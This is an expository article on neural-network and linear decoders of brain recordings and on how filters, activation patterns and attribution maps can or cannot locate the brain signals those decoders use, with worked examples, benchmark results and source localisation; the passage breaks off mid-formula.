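# What neural networks learn when they decode brain activity, and how far explanation methods can show it

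## Brain recordings, decoders and three questions about what was learned

A brain decoder is a model that uses a recording of a person's brain activity to predict something about that person, called the target, such as the word they hear, the picture they look at or the movement they imagine. Neural networks have become common decoders because they can learn from the raw signal, without a researcher deciding in advance which of its features matter. Engineers build decoders to help people with paralysis communicate or control a device. Neuroscientists also use them to find out where and when the brain handles a task.

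Accuracy is not enough when a decoder is used as an instrument to study the brain. A network that tells left-hand from right-hand movement nine times out of ten has found some signal that differs between the two, but its accuracy doesn't identify that signal, which may come from the eyes rather than the brain.

### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes are large and far from the cells, so they register only the combined activity of many neurons. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains which activity adds up to a measurable signal. The spikes that neurons fire last about 0.3 milliseconds and rarely coincide closely enough to add up. The voltage changes that follow in the receiving cells last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap. They add up best in pyramidal cells, which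 are parallel to each other and perpendicular to the surface of the cortex.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of neuronal activity, which the skull distorts less than electrical signals. It needs a magnetically shielded room, and its few hundred sensors still average over millions of neurons (Csaky, 2023, *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*). For electrocorticography (ECoG), a surgeon lays a grid of electrodes directly on the brain, where the signal reflects tens of thousands of neurons. Only patients who need surgery anyway can take part. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, signals from electrodes inside the brain are typically ten times larger than those recorded at the scalp, because cortex and bone weaken the currents on the way out.

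All three methods follow brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the changes in blood flow that follow neuronal activity, on a scale of seconds. But it measures them in hundreds of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, of around half a cubic millimetre each.

Each electrode, MEG sensor or voxel gives one channel. The populations of neurons that produce the signals are called sources. The eyes, heart and muscles are also sources, and their activity reaches the same channels and is often stronger than the neurons' activity.

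### The forward model

Currents from a source spread through the whole head. In the simplest physical description, a uniform conductor, currents I₁, I₂, … at positions r₁, r₂, … produce at position r the voltage

φ(r) = (1 / 4πσ) · Σᵢ Iᵢ / |r − rᵢ|,

where σ is the conductivity of the tissue. The voltage fades with distance but has no sharp edge, so an electrode registers near and distant sources alike. *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach* stresses another property of the formula: it is linear. The contributions of all neurons simply add up.

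That is the physical ground for the linear forward model, a description of how sources produce the measured signals. In the notation of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, it reads

x(n) = A s(n) + ε(n).

The index n numbers the samples, which are usually points in time. The vector x(n) holds the values of all M channels in sample n, and s(n) holds the activity of the K sources. A is a table with M rows and K columns. Its entry in row m and column k gives the strength and sign with which source k appears in channel m, so column k is the activation pattern of source k. The last term, ε(n), is noise, which here means everything the K sources don't explain.

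Only x is measured, and many combinations of A and s fit it equally well. For any invertible matrix Q, the patterns AQ⁻¹ and the sources Qs yield the same data, so recovering the sources always requires extra assumptions.

fMRI measures signals inside the brain, so they do not mix on their way through the skull. Haufe and colleagues still consider the equation adequate for fMRI, assuming that each voxel sums several simultaneous processes.

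### A decoder from input to output

A decoder works in the opposite direction, using the channels to predict something behind the signals, such as which hand a person moved. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*, trained several networks to decode imagined and executed movements. Each trial is a table with one row per electrode and one column per time step, paired with a label such as "left hand" or "right hand". Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions fit the labels, and the network is then tested on new trials.

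Their smallest network is based on an older method, filter bank common spatial patterns, which splits the EEG into frequency bands, combines the signals from the electrodes, measures the power of the result and passes it to a classifier. The network learns the feature extraction and the classifier together, whereas the older method fits them separately.

It starts with a temporal filter, which slides along each channel c and replaces every value with a weighted sum of its neighbours in time:

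u_c(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) x_c(t − τ).

If the weights h rise and fall ten times a second, a 10 Hz rhythm passes and most other frequencies cancel. A spatial filter then adds up the channels, each with its own weight:

v(t) = Σ_c w_c u_c(t).

Each electrode records a mixture of sources, so this filter combines signals from all electrodes. Its weights can be negative, which lets it subtract what two electrodes share. The network squares v(t), averages over time and takes the logarithm. The result, p, measures the strength of the extracted rhythm. A classifier turns a weighted sum of such values into a probability.

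Imagining a hand movement typically weakens the alpha and beta rhythms (about 8 to 30 Hz) over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. Suppose one spatial filter extracts the rhythm from the left motor cortex and another extracts it from the right, each with power 1 at rest. If imagining a right-hand movement halves the power on the left, the log power there is p_left = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, while on the right it remains p_right = log 1 = 0. A classifier that computes z = p_right − p_left then gets z ≈ 0.69, and 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives a probability of about two thirds for the right hand. A real network learns dozens of filters and mixes their outputs.

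The networks of Schirrmeister and colleagues matched or surpassed the older method, and visualisations indicated that they had learned to use power in the alpha, beta and high gamma bands, as expected from physiology. But training did not require them to use these bands. It rewarded only correct labels, and a network can produce those using any signal that differs between left and right trials.

### Foundation models

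EEG foundation models are much larger networks that learn in two stages. In the usual design, developers first cut unlabelled recordings into short patches, hide some and train the network to fill the gaps. REVE reconstructs the hidden waveform, while LaBraM predicts which entry in a learned codebook corresponds to the hidden patch. *EEG-FM-Compass*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that LaBraM was pretrained on about 2,500 hours of recordings and REVE on 61,415. Researchers then use labelled trials to adapt the model to a task, either by fine-tuning all its parameters or by freezing it and training only a small classifier on top.

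*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared a REVE model of 69 million parameters with EEGNet, a specialised network of 3,400. The difference in size matters for interpretation because REVE and LaBraM both pass their patches through many layers of attention, which relate patches to one another. No single spatial filter in those layers sums up what the model extracts.

The benchmarks of 2026 disagree on whether the pretraining helps. The most favourable, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compared 30 foundation models with 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks and found the foundation models ahead on most of them. In *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026), the foundation models REVE and LaBraM rank first and second over 36 tasks, but the paper calls their lead marginal. Širca and colleagues found that their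 top six models, including EEGNet, were within six percentage points of each other on average.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how the benchmarks test models. Liu and colleagues used a dataset with four imagined movements, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. When the models had to decode recordings from people who were not in the training data, the foundation model CBraMod reached 53.0% and the best specialised network 46.8%. With a few training trials from the same person, a classical pipeline of spatial filters and a linear classifier reached 60.6%, while CBraMod reached only about 50%. Results also depend on whether the pretrained model is frozen. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) found frozen representations of limited use across 58 tasks, but Širca and colleagues traced much of that weakness to averaging a model's outputs before classification.

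The benefit of pretraining depends most on the kind of task. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, compared 23 frozen pretrained models with untrained copies. They scored the models with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Pretraining added 0.162 for sleep staging, 0.105 for clinical classification and 0.029 for imagined movement, but nothing for brief responses to a stimulus. They then pretrained a model on recordings whose waveforms they had scrambled, keeping only the power spectra and the relations between channels. It transferred to new tasks as well as a model pretrained on intact EEG (0.349 against 0.347). A supervised EEGNet trained on signals scrambled in the same way lost most of its ability to decode imagined movement. So pretraining a network to fill in hidden patches of a recording seems to teach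 it mainly about spectra and the relations between channels, which is enough for sleep staging but leaves out much of what distinguishes one imagined movement from another.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) similarly reports that, on imagined movement, none of the six models it tested beat a simple baseline that used only the power in five frequency bands. These results do not fully agree with those of Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole models and found that pretraining helped all ten they examined. For imagined movement, at least, a small specialised network is still competitive with foundation models.

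### Three questions

Whatever the size of the decoder, a good score leaves three questions open.

1. Which inputs change the network's output? This is a question about the network. One answers it by altering a channel, a time window or a frequency band and watching the prediction; an attribution map tries to give such an answer for every part of the input at once.
2. Which parts of the recording are statistically related to the target? This is a question about the data, and its answer would be the same if nobody had trained a network. A channel is related to the target if its values are distributed differently in left-hand and right-hand trials.
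3. Which brain process produces that relation? This is a question about the person. A difference in voltage may come from the imagined movement or from a confound, something else that happens to vary along with it.

The answers to these three questions can differ completely, but the questions are easy to confuse because in a well-behaved experiment the answers may coincide. Haufe and colleagues describe a case with two channels, one carrying the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, the other only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives a large weight to a channel that carries none of the signal of interest. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) trained LaBraM on a dataset in which a marker on the left or right of a screen tells people which fist to clench, or to imagine clenching. In many runs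 the attribution maps pointed to the eyes, possibly because people looked towards the marker.

A made-up experiment combines the two. The variable y is +1 in right-hand trials and −1 in left-hand trials. The eyes follow the marker, so the eye signal equals y. The heartbeat h is the same in both kinds of trial. The imagined movement produces a weaker signal, 0.5y, mixed with unrelated background activity b. A decoder that computes x₁ − x₂ obtains (y + h) − h = y, so it classifies every trial correctly.

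| Channel | Content | Changes the output? | Related to the target? | Origin of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, beside the right eye | y + h | yes | yes | eyes turning to the marker |
| x₂, away from the eyes | h | yes | no | none |
| x₃, over the motor cortex | 0.5y + b | no | yes | imagined movement |

The process that the experimenter set out to study appears only in x₃, the one channel that has no influence on this perfect decoder.

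A neuroscientist who read the decoder's weights as a map of the imagined movement would report two wrong places and miss the right one. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who makes the same error when deciding where to cut, and who may then remove tissue that a function depends on while sparing unrelated tissue. Even a correct list of related channels would not be enough, because the surgeon needs to know whether the patient will still be able to move the hand after the operation.

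The weight on x₂ is less of a concern for someone building a brain-computer interface. The device has to identify the user's intention correctly, so the weight is welcome if subtracting the heartbeat helps. The weight on x₁ is a problem, however, because at home no marker on the screen shows which hand the user has in mind, and a user with severe paralysis may not be able to move their eyes at all. A decoder that was perfect in the laboratory would then have no usable signal.

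## Filters and activation patterns: why a large weight does not locate a signal

A linear decoder multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the results. Haufe and colleagues say it is a widespread misconception that these weights, plotted on an outline of the head, map the brain activity behind the prediction. An example with two channels can show why this is wrong.

### Weights that cancel noise

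In the heartbeat case described earlier, write s for the signal of interest and d for the disturbance, the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d.

The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are (1, −1). Two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal.

The sign of a weight can also be misleading. If x₂ were 0.5s + d, the weights (2, −2) would recover s, so x₂ would have a negative weight even though its voltage rises with s.

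The same thing happens across time points. A classifier that separates responses to a stimulus from resting activity may subtract the signal before the stimulus from the signal after it, which gives a large weight to an interval that contains no response to the stimulus.

In a less obvious example from Haufe and colleagues, the channel without the signal gets the larger weight, and a positive one. There are two classes of trials, say imagined right-hand and left-hand movements. The two channels have the means μ₊ = (1.5, 0) in one class and μ₋ = (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each class they follow a Gaussian distribution with the covariance matrix (a semicolon separates the rows)

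Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

The distribution of x₂ is the same in both classes, so on its own this channel is useless for telling them apart. The best classifier for such data is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 · 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

w ∝ (1/0.063) · [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] · (3, 0)ᵀ ≈ (7.1, 14.3)ᵀ ∝ (1, 2)ᵀ.

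Channel x₂ carries no class signal, but it gets twice the weight of x₁ because the noise in the two channels has negative covariance. When x₂ is 0.1 above its mean, the noise in x₁ is on average 0.2 below its own mean, since −0.30/0.15 = −2. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ therefore removes the part of the noise in x₁ that can be predicted from x₂. The class means stay at ±1.5, but the noise variance drops from 1.02 to 0.42 and the share of misclassified trials from about 7% to about 1%.

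The second weight is twice the size of the first partly because x₂ varies much less than x₁. Rescaling both channels to the same variance would still leave the second weight at about 0.43 times the size of the first. Statisticians call a channel like x₂ a suppressor variable, and nonlinear networks can use such inputs too.

### From the filter to the pattern

A decoder that extracts K signals from M channels computes

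ŝ(n) = Wᵀx(n).

Each column of W is the filter for one extracted signal. The hat on ŝ marks it as an estimate. A filter has to let the signal through and block everything else in the recording, so its weights depend on all the noise sources as well as the signal.

An activation pattern describes the opposite direction, from the extracted signal back to the channels:

x(n) = A ŝ(n) + ε(n).

This is the forward model again, with the decoder's own output in place of the unknown sources, so each column of A is now the pattern of one extracted signal. Haufe and colleagues proved that the filters determine the patterns:

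A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

The theorem requires that the remainder ε be uncorrelated with the extracted signals, E[εŝᵀ] = 0, where E is the average over samples. It also assumes that all variables have mean zero, and that no extracted signal is a weighted sum of the others, because Cov(ŝ) would then have no inverse.

The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Multiply the forward model by ŝᵀ from the right and average over the samples:

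E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ].

The last term is zero by assumption. On the left, ŝᵀ = xᵀW, so E[xŝᵀ] = E[xxᵀ]W = Cov(x)W. On the right, E[ŝŝᵀ] = Cov(ŝ), and multiplying by its inverse gives the theorem. Conversely, if we compute A from the formula, the remainder x − Aŝ is uncorrelated with ŝ. Every linear decoder therefore has exactly one such set of patterns.

For a single extracted signal the formula reduces to

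a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ),

the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output, up to a constant factor. In the Gaussian example, the difference between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, which makes it 3.27 over all trials. The pattern is then

a ∝ [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] · (1, 2)ᵀ = (2.67, 0)ᵀ ∝ (1, 0)ᵀ.

The activation pattern correctly assigns the signal to x₁ alone. The heartbeat example gives the same result. If s has variance 1, d has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated, then Cov(x) = [5, 4; 4, 4], and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1)ᵀ gives the pattern (1, 0)ᵀ.

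Regression also gives the pattern, as Parra and colleagues proposed in 2005. The method models each channel as a weighted sum of the extracted signals and chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. The residuals of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its predictors, which is the condition of the theorem, so the fitted weights are again A. This method makes it easy to include prior knowledge. For example, a researcher who expects the signal in only a few channels can add a penalty that pushes small pattern entries to zero.

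If the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the extracted signals are also uncorrelated, the filter and pattern are proportional because Cov(x) only multiplies the weights by a constant. If the channels are uncorrelated but differ in variance, the filter and pattern still have the same signs and zeros, but the sizes of their values differ. Real recordings hardly ever come close to either case. In EEG, correlated channels are unavoidable because every source spreads to many electrodes.

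Training a decoder to use only a few channels does not help locate the signal, because a sparse filter can decode a signal that is present in many channels. If x₁ = s and x₂ is s plus some noise, the decoder needs only x₁. Its filter is (1, 0), but the pattern is (1, 1) because the signal is in both channels. The reverse can also happen, as when the filter (1, −1) uses two channels to decode a signal that is in only one.

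### Patterns in simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal followed the class label, with some random variation. It appeared in the upper left corner and, with the opposite sign, in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label appeared in the upper right corner and also in the upper left, overlapping the signal there. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, each with a different random noise covariance. On every dataset they trained logistic regression classifiers, with and without a penalty on the weights, and correlated the resulting maps with the true pattern.

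| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, penalty favouring few nonzero weights (L1) | 0.65 |
| Filter, penalty on large weights (L2) | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns of these classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where only the distractor was active. These weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have found that they differed from zero. Such a test cannot show that a weight locates a signal, because weights that cancel noise also differ reliably from zero.

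The simulation favours the patterns in some respects, because its data obeyed a linear forward model and had many more samples than channels. But the patterns were also more plausible than the filters on real EEG, recorded from one person who sat in a parked car for five minutes with closed eyes. From the 59 channels, Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms in the alpha band and tested how well a single small current source in the brain could account for each map. The best-fitting source reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56. Three of the rhythms came from the back of the head, yet all five filters had their largest weights over the centre. Nobody knows the true sources in this recording, but the patterns at least resemble what a brain source could produce at the scalp.

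### A pattern inherits the decoder's mistakes

The condition that ε be uncorrelated with ŝ holds by construction for every linear decoder, good or bad, so it doesn't guarantee that ŝ is the signal of interest or that ε contains all of the noise.

Suppose that training in the heartbeat example ends with the weights (1, −0.9) instead of (1, −1). The decoder then extracts s + 0.1d. With the variances above, this output correlates with the true signal at 0.98, which most researchers would be very happy with. But the pattern is now proportional to (1.4, 0.4), so x₂ seems to contain the signal at more than a quarter of its strength in x₁. This happens because the disturbance is so strong that even a tenth of it noticeably changes the pattern.

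Haufe and colleagues therefore advise looking at a pattern only together with the signal behind it, and suggest using the decoder's accuracy on new data as a rough guide to whether the pattern is worth interpreting. This is sensible, but in the example just given the accuracy would not have indicated a problem.

Penalties on the weights have a similar effect. They are essential when there are few trials and many channels, and they often improve the extracted signal. But a very strong penalty pushes the filter towards the covariance between each channel and the target. In the heartbeat example that filter is (1, 0), so the decoder no longer subtracts the disturbance. It extracts x₁ = s + d, and the pattern becomes (5, 4), or (1, 0.8) after rescaling. Here the filter happens to mark only the right channel, but converting it into a pattern wrongly marks the second channel too.

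### What the decoder adds to a channel-by-channel analysis

In the simulation, the covariance of each channel with the label recovered the true pattern as well as any classifier did. For decoders fitted by ordinary least squares this is no coincidence. Their weights are w = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where y is the target, and inserting them into the theorem gives

a ∝ Cov(x) Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

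The two matrices cancel, leaving the covariance of each channel with the target, which can be computed without training a decoder. Linear discriminant analysis is a special case. Its pattern is the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0) in the Gaussian example. Haufe and colleagues say that such a decoder improves prediction but not interpretability.

The decoder's contribution must therefore lie elsewhere. Its accuracy on new trials measures how much information the combined channels carry about the target, which no single covariance can measure. Some signals also have no known target to correlate with the channels. The alpha rhythms of the person in the car, for example, had to be extracted first. With a penalty, or an error measure other than squared error, the pattern does differ from the covariance with the target, but the strong penalty example shows that this difference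 need not be an improvement.

Covariance is not always better than correlation. In the simulation, correlation did worse because it drops wherever the distractor is strong, even if the signal there is just as strong as elsewhere. But covariance grows with a channel's amplitude. For example, a brain signal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with a unit-variance target has a covariance of 0.9 with that target. An eye artefact with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.05 has a covariance of 2.5, so it dominates the map. Haufe and colleagues recommend correlation for such cases.

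Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*. The pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, since a ∝ Cov(x, ŝ), so two decoders with the same predictions have the same pattern, no matter which channels they use. To demonstrate this, Mauri and colleagues trained two linear models to predict people's age from anatomical brain scans of 2,600 participants. In one model, they forced all weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain. In the other, they did the same outside a single hemisphere. Both predicted age nearly as well as an unrestricted model, with average errors within 6% of that model's. Their patterns looked almost identical and extended over regions that the models had not used.

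Mauri and colleagues conclude that the transformation is unfit to explain how a decoder arrives at its predictions. They are right, but patterns can still be used to describe the recording. In the made-up experiment with the eyes, the heartbeat and the motor cortex, the decoder had the weights (1, −1, 0) and extracted y exactly. Its pattern is (1, 0, 0.5). The value for the heartbeat channel is zero although the decoder uses that channel, and the value for the motor cortex is nonzero although the decoder ignores it. The pattern correctly describes which channels are related to the target, but someone who reads it as a list of the decoder's inputs will be wrong about the heartbeat and the motor cortex.

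It also leaves the eye as the strongest entry. The theorem cannot separate an eye movement from an imagined hand movement if the two always occur together. The same is true of two brain processes that vary together, so the pattern of one will include channels that reflect the other. Haufe and colleagues point out that no analysis of the data alone can reveal whether such a correlation comes from how the brain works or from a poorly designed experiment.

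### When the weights are good enough

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the examples against weight maps are special cases with a weak signal. To test how common the problem is, they added an artificial signal to a real ECoG recording, taken from 38 usable electrodes in a patient with epilepsy who rested for five minutes with closed eyes. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B, and raised the high-frequency power in the A trials for one second. They varied the number of channels with this added signal from 2 to 38, and its strength from one to eight times the noise level.

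They trained two linear classifiers. The first, a support vector machine, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and the second, a sparse variant, groups the weights by channel and drops unneeded channels. Both sometimes gave sizeable weights to channels without the signal, but mainly when the signal was weak, and these channels rarely reached the top ten. For the support vector machine, the similarity between the weights and the true signal averaged 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 across whole channels, where 1 means the same shape.

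Testing each channel separately also produced errors. With strong signals, it flagged channels that contained no added signal, despite a correction for multiple tests. With very weak signals, it found few of the right channels, while the classifiers could still separate the conditions better than chance. Combining channels therefore has an advantage, but more for detecting a signal than for locating it.

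The study is useful evidence against the idea that weight maps are always meaningless, but that evidence is limited. It used noise from one patient and added the signal without regard to how that noise correlates across channels. Ranking in the top ten is also a lenient test for sparse signals. If only two channels carry the signal, any list of ten must contain at least eight that do not, unless the decoder drops most channels altogether. Sparse signals are normal in ECoG, where only 2% to 20% of channels typically respond selectively to a condition, by the study's estimate.

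A stronger signal doesn't help every decoder, either. If the class means in the Gaussian example were ten times farther apart, linear discriminant analysis would still weight the channels in a ratio of 1 to 2, because the ratio depends only on the noise covariance. A support vector machine depends mostly on the trials nearest the boundary, so cancelling noise helps it little once the classes are far apart. This may be why its false positives disappeared. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it is hard to know which of their simulated situations a real dataset resembles, and a map is of little use to a researcher who must already know the answer to trust it.

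### How reproducible the maps are

Even a correct formula depends on estimates of Cov(x) and W, which vary from sample to sample. Most of the evidence on this variation comes from fMRI studies that predict differences between people rather than between trials. Their inputs are functional connections, which are correlations between the signals of two brain regions while a person rests.

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into two groups of 200 and trained the same kind of model on each. They compared the two maps of 70,500 weights using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical maps and around 0 for unrelated ones. For predicting vocabulary with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the agreement averaged 0.15. Converting the weights into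 patterns raised it to 0.36, but its standard deviation across the repeated splits also rose, from 0.04 to 0.18. For fluid intelligence, the patterns agreed at 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With this much variation, researchers running a single study of this size could not tell whether their map was fairly reproducible or not reproducible at all.

The usual check would not reveal the problem. Many studies train a model on overlapping parts of one dataset during cross-validation and treat agreement between the resulting maps as a sign of reliability. But in tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their participants. Tian and Zalesky found that this overlap inflates estimates of reliability, and they recommend comparing groups with no participants in common.

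Activation patterns become considerably more reliable with more participants. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) predicted 36 measures of behaviour in 5,260 children. Between halves of about 2,600 children, the patterns agreed at 0.75 on average for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The original weights remained unreliable even at this sample size.

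The two studies disagree about the simplest alternative, which is to compute statistics separately for each connection. Tian and Zalesky found these statistics slightly more reliable than model weights, while Chen and colleagues found them much less reliable than patterns. The penalty may explain part of the patterns' advantage. A model with tens of thousands of connections needs a strong penalty, and Haufe and colleagues showed that a strong penalty smooths the pattern along the correlations between channels. Those correlations are much the same in every large sample, so the smoothing should make the maps agree better even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

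Chen and colleagues also proved that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a small error. In the heartbeat example with the strong penalty, any large sample would reproduce the pattern (1, 0.8), so the pattern is reliable even though its entry for x₂ is false.

Converting weights into patterns is now routine, and some studies conclude more from it than the theorem supports. Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, recorded MEG from 28 adults who chose between familiar and new options. They estimated activity across the cortex, trained a classifier at each moment and converted its weights into patterns. Because the signs can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes are labelled, they kept only the absolute values, and they interpret the result as "genuine physiological engagement". A large value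 means that a region's estimated activity varies with the classifier's output. But absolute values of noisy estimates average above zero even in a region with no signal, so a positive value is little evidence of a signal until it is compared with what noise alone would produce.

The theorem applies to linear decoders, and as Csaky notes, it yields one pattern for a whole dataset rather than one for each trial. With the regression version, one can get a pattern for any signal a network computes by regressing the channels on that signal, even if later stages are nonlinear. A network usually has many jointly trained filters whose outputs correlate, so the formula must keep Cov(ŝ)⁻¹. Without this term, the pattern for one output would also reflect what that output shares with the others.

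## Recovering sources from a network's first layers

The theorem about activation patterns requires a linear decoder. A neural network as a whole is not linear, but many networks for brain recordings begin with linear layers, and the theorem applies to those. In a common design, these layers form parallel branches, each with one spatial and one temporal filter, and the rest of the network receives only the branches' outputs. If training tunes each branch to one source, researchers should be able to use the branch's two filters to work out where the source is and how its activity changes over time.

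Zubarev, Zetter and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive neural network classifier for decoding MEG signals*, built two such networks, both based on the assumption that a small number of sources mix linearly in the sensors. The simpler one, LF-CNN, pairs each of its 32 spatial filters with its own temporal filter. In the other, VAR-CNN, every temporal filter draws on all 32 spatially filtered signals, so the network can also use interactions between them. VAR-CNN was slightly more accurate on people whose recordings it had not been trained on. It correctly classified 85.9% of trials with five kinds of sensory stimuli, against 83.1% for LF-CNN, and 76.3% of trials with imagined hand movements and rest, against 74.2%. But a temporal filter in VAR-CNN does not belong to a single spatial filter, so Zubarev and colleagues interpreted only LF-CNN.

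One way to recover sources from a network's first layers is to multiply each spatial filter by the covariance matrix of the recording, as Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear decoders. In *Decoding and interpreting cortical signals with a compact convolutional neural network*, Petrosyan, Sinkin and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong covariance matrix for a branch that has both a spatial and a temporal filter. Training adjusts the two filters together, so the spatial filter only has to cancel what the temporal filter doesn't remove.

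### Two filters, two covariance matrices

A branch with spatial weights w and temporal weights h computes

v(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) wᵀx(t − τ).

Both operations are linear, so their order makes no difference. Suppose the temporal filter comes first and acts on every channel separately:

u(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) x(t − τ),  v(t) = wᵀu(t).

Now w is an ordinary linear filter, but its input is u rather than x. The theorem for linear decoders then gives the spatial pattern

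a ∝ Cov(u) w,

the covariance of the temporally filtered data times the spatial weights.

If the spatial filter comes first, it produces a single signal q(t) = wᵀx(t). The temporal filter combines the last T values of this signal, which we can collect in a vector **q**(t) = (q(t), q(t − 1), …, q(t − T + 1)), so that v(t) = hᵀ**q**(t). These T values now play the role of the channels, and the same theorem gives the temporal pattern

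p ∝ Cov(**q**) h,

the covariance of the spatially filtered data times the temporal weights. Each entry of p measures how strongly the signal at one delay varies with the output of the branch.

Using the covariance of the unfiltered recording can give the wrong pattern. Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is a 20 Hz rhythm with variance 1 and d is an unrelated 5 Hz disturbance with variance 4. If the temporal filter passes 20 Hz and blocks 5 Hz, the spatial filter doesn't need to subtract the disturbance, so its weights can be (1, 0). Apart from sensor noise, the covariance after temporal filtering is Cov(u) = [1, 0; 0, 0], and the rule gives the correct pattern (1, 0). The covariance of the unfiltered recording is [5, 4; 4, 4], and multiplying it by the same weights gives (5, 4). This pattern implies that x₂ contains the rhythm at 80% of its strength in x₁, when x₂ contains only the disturbance.

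Temporal weights can mislead in the same way. For long filters, multiplying the weights by Cov(**q**) amounts to multiplying the filter's gain H(f) by the power S(f) of the signal q at each frequency f. Suppose a source has power 4 at 10 Hz and power 1 at 20 Hz, and the spatial filter has failed to remove a disturbance with power 12 at 10 Hz. The filter that estimates the source with the smallest squared error passes each frequency in proportion to the source's share of the power there, so its gain is 4/16 = 0.25 at 10 Hz and 1/1 = 1 at 20 Hz. Someone looking only at the filter would conclude that the source oscillates mainly at 20 Hz. Multiplying gain by power gives the pattern, which is 16 · 0.25 = 4 at 10 Hz and 1 · 1 = 1 at 20 Hz and matches the source's true spectrum.

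The pattern matches the source only because this filter is the best possible estimator. In their derivation, Petrosyan and colleagues assume that training finds such a filter and that the remaining activity is uncorrelated with the source. But training does not require any branch to reconstruct a source, and the later layers can also filter in time. If the branch in the example left all frequencies unchanged, the pattern would be 16 and 1, the combined spectrum of the source and the disturbance. The two rules therefore describe a source only as well as the branch isolates it, although they always describe how the branch's output is related to its input.

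Petrosyan and colleagues tested the rules on simulated recordings, in which some sources drove a movement and others were unrelated to it. Patterns that took both filters into account came closer to the simulated sources than the weights themselves or patterns from unfiltered data. They then trained their network on ECoG recordings from a public competition, made while patients moved individual fingers. Each branch measured the changing strength of a rhythm, and a linear layer estimated finger movements from these measurements. The network performed about as well as the competition's winners without hand-designed features. Its patterns were physiologically plausible, though that is weaker evidence than the simulations provide.

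### From a pattern to the cortex

For ECoG, a spatial pattern shows roughly where the sources are, because the electrodes lie on the brain. For MEG and EEG, the pattern only gives values at sensors outside the head. Finding the sources behind these values is called the inverse problem.

The usual approach starts with a forward model for thousands of candidate locations in the cortex. From the shape of the head and the positions of the sensors, software computes the pattern that a small current at each location would produce. These patterns form the columns of a matrix G, and the task is to find currents j that satisfy

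G j ≈ a.

A typical model has 5,124 locations with three possible current directions each. That makes 15,372 unknowns, but an MEG system may have only 208 sensors. Infinitely many combinations of currents therefore fit the same pattern of sensor readings exactly.

*Improving spatial localization in MEG inverse imaging by leveraging intersubject anatomical differences* points out that more sensors would not solve the problem, because different sources can produce identical fields outside the head. *Biomagnetism* gives the example of a perfectly spherical head, where a current that points straight outwards produces no magnetic field outside. Adding such a current to any solution would not change the measurement. A unique answer therefore requires extra assumptions, and *Bioelectromagnetism in Human Brain Research* distinguishes methods by what they assume, such as a few point-like currents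 or activity spread over the whole cortex.

The minimum-norm estimate belongs to the second kind. It looks for currents that fit the pattern while keeping the sum of their squares small, that is, it minimises

‖a − G j‖² + λ²‖j‖²,

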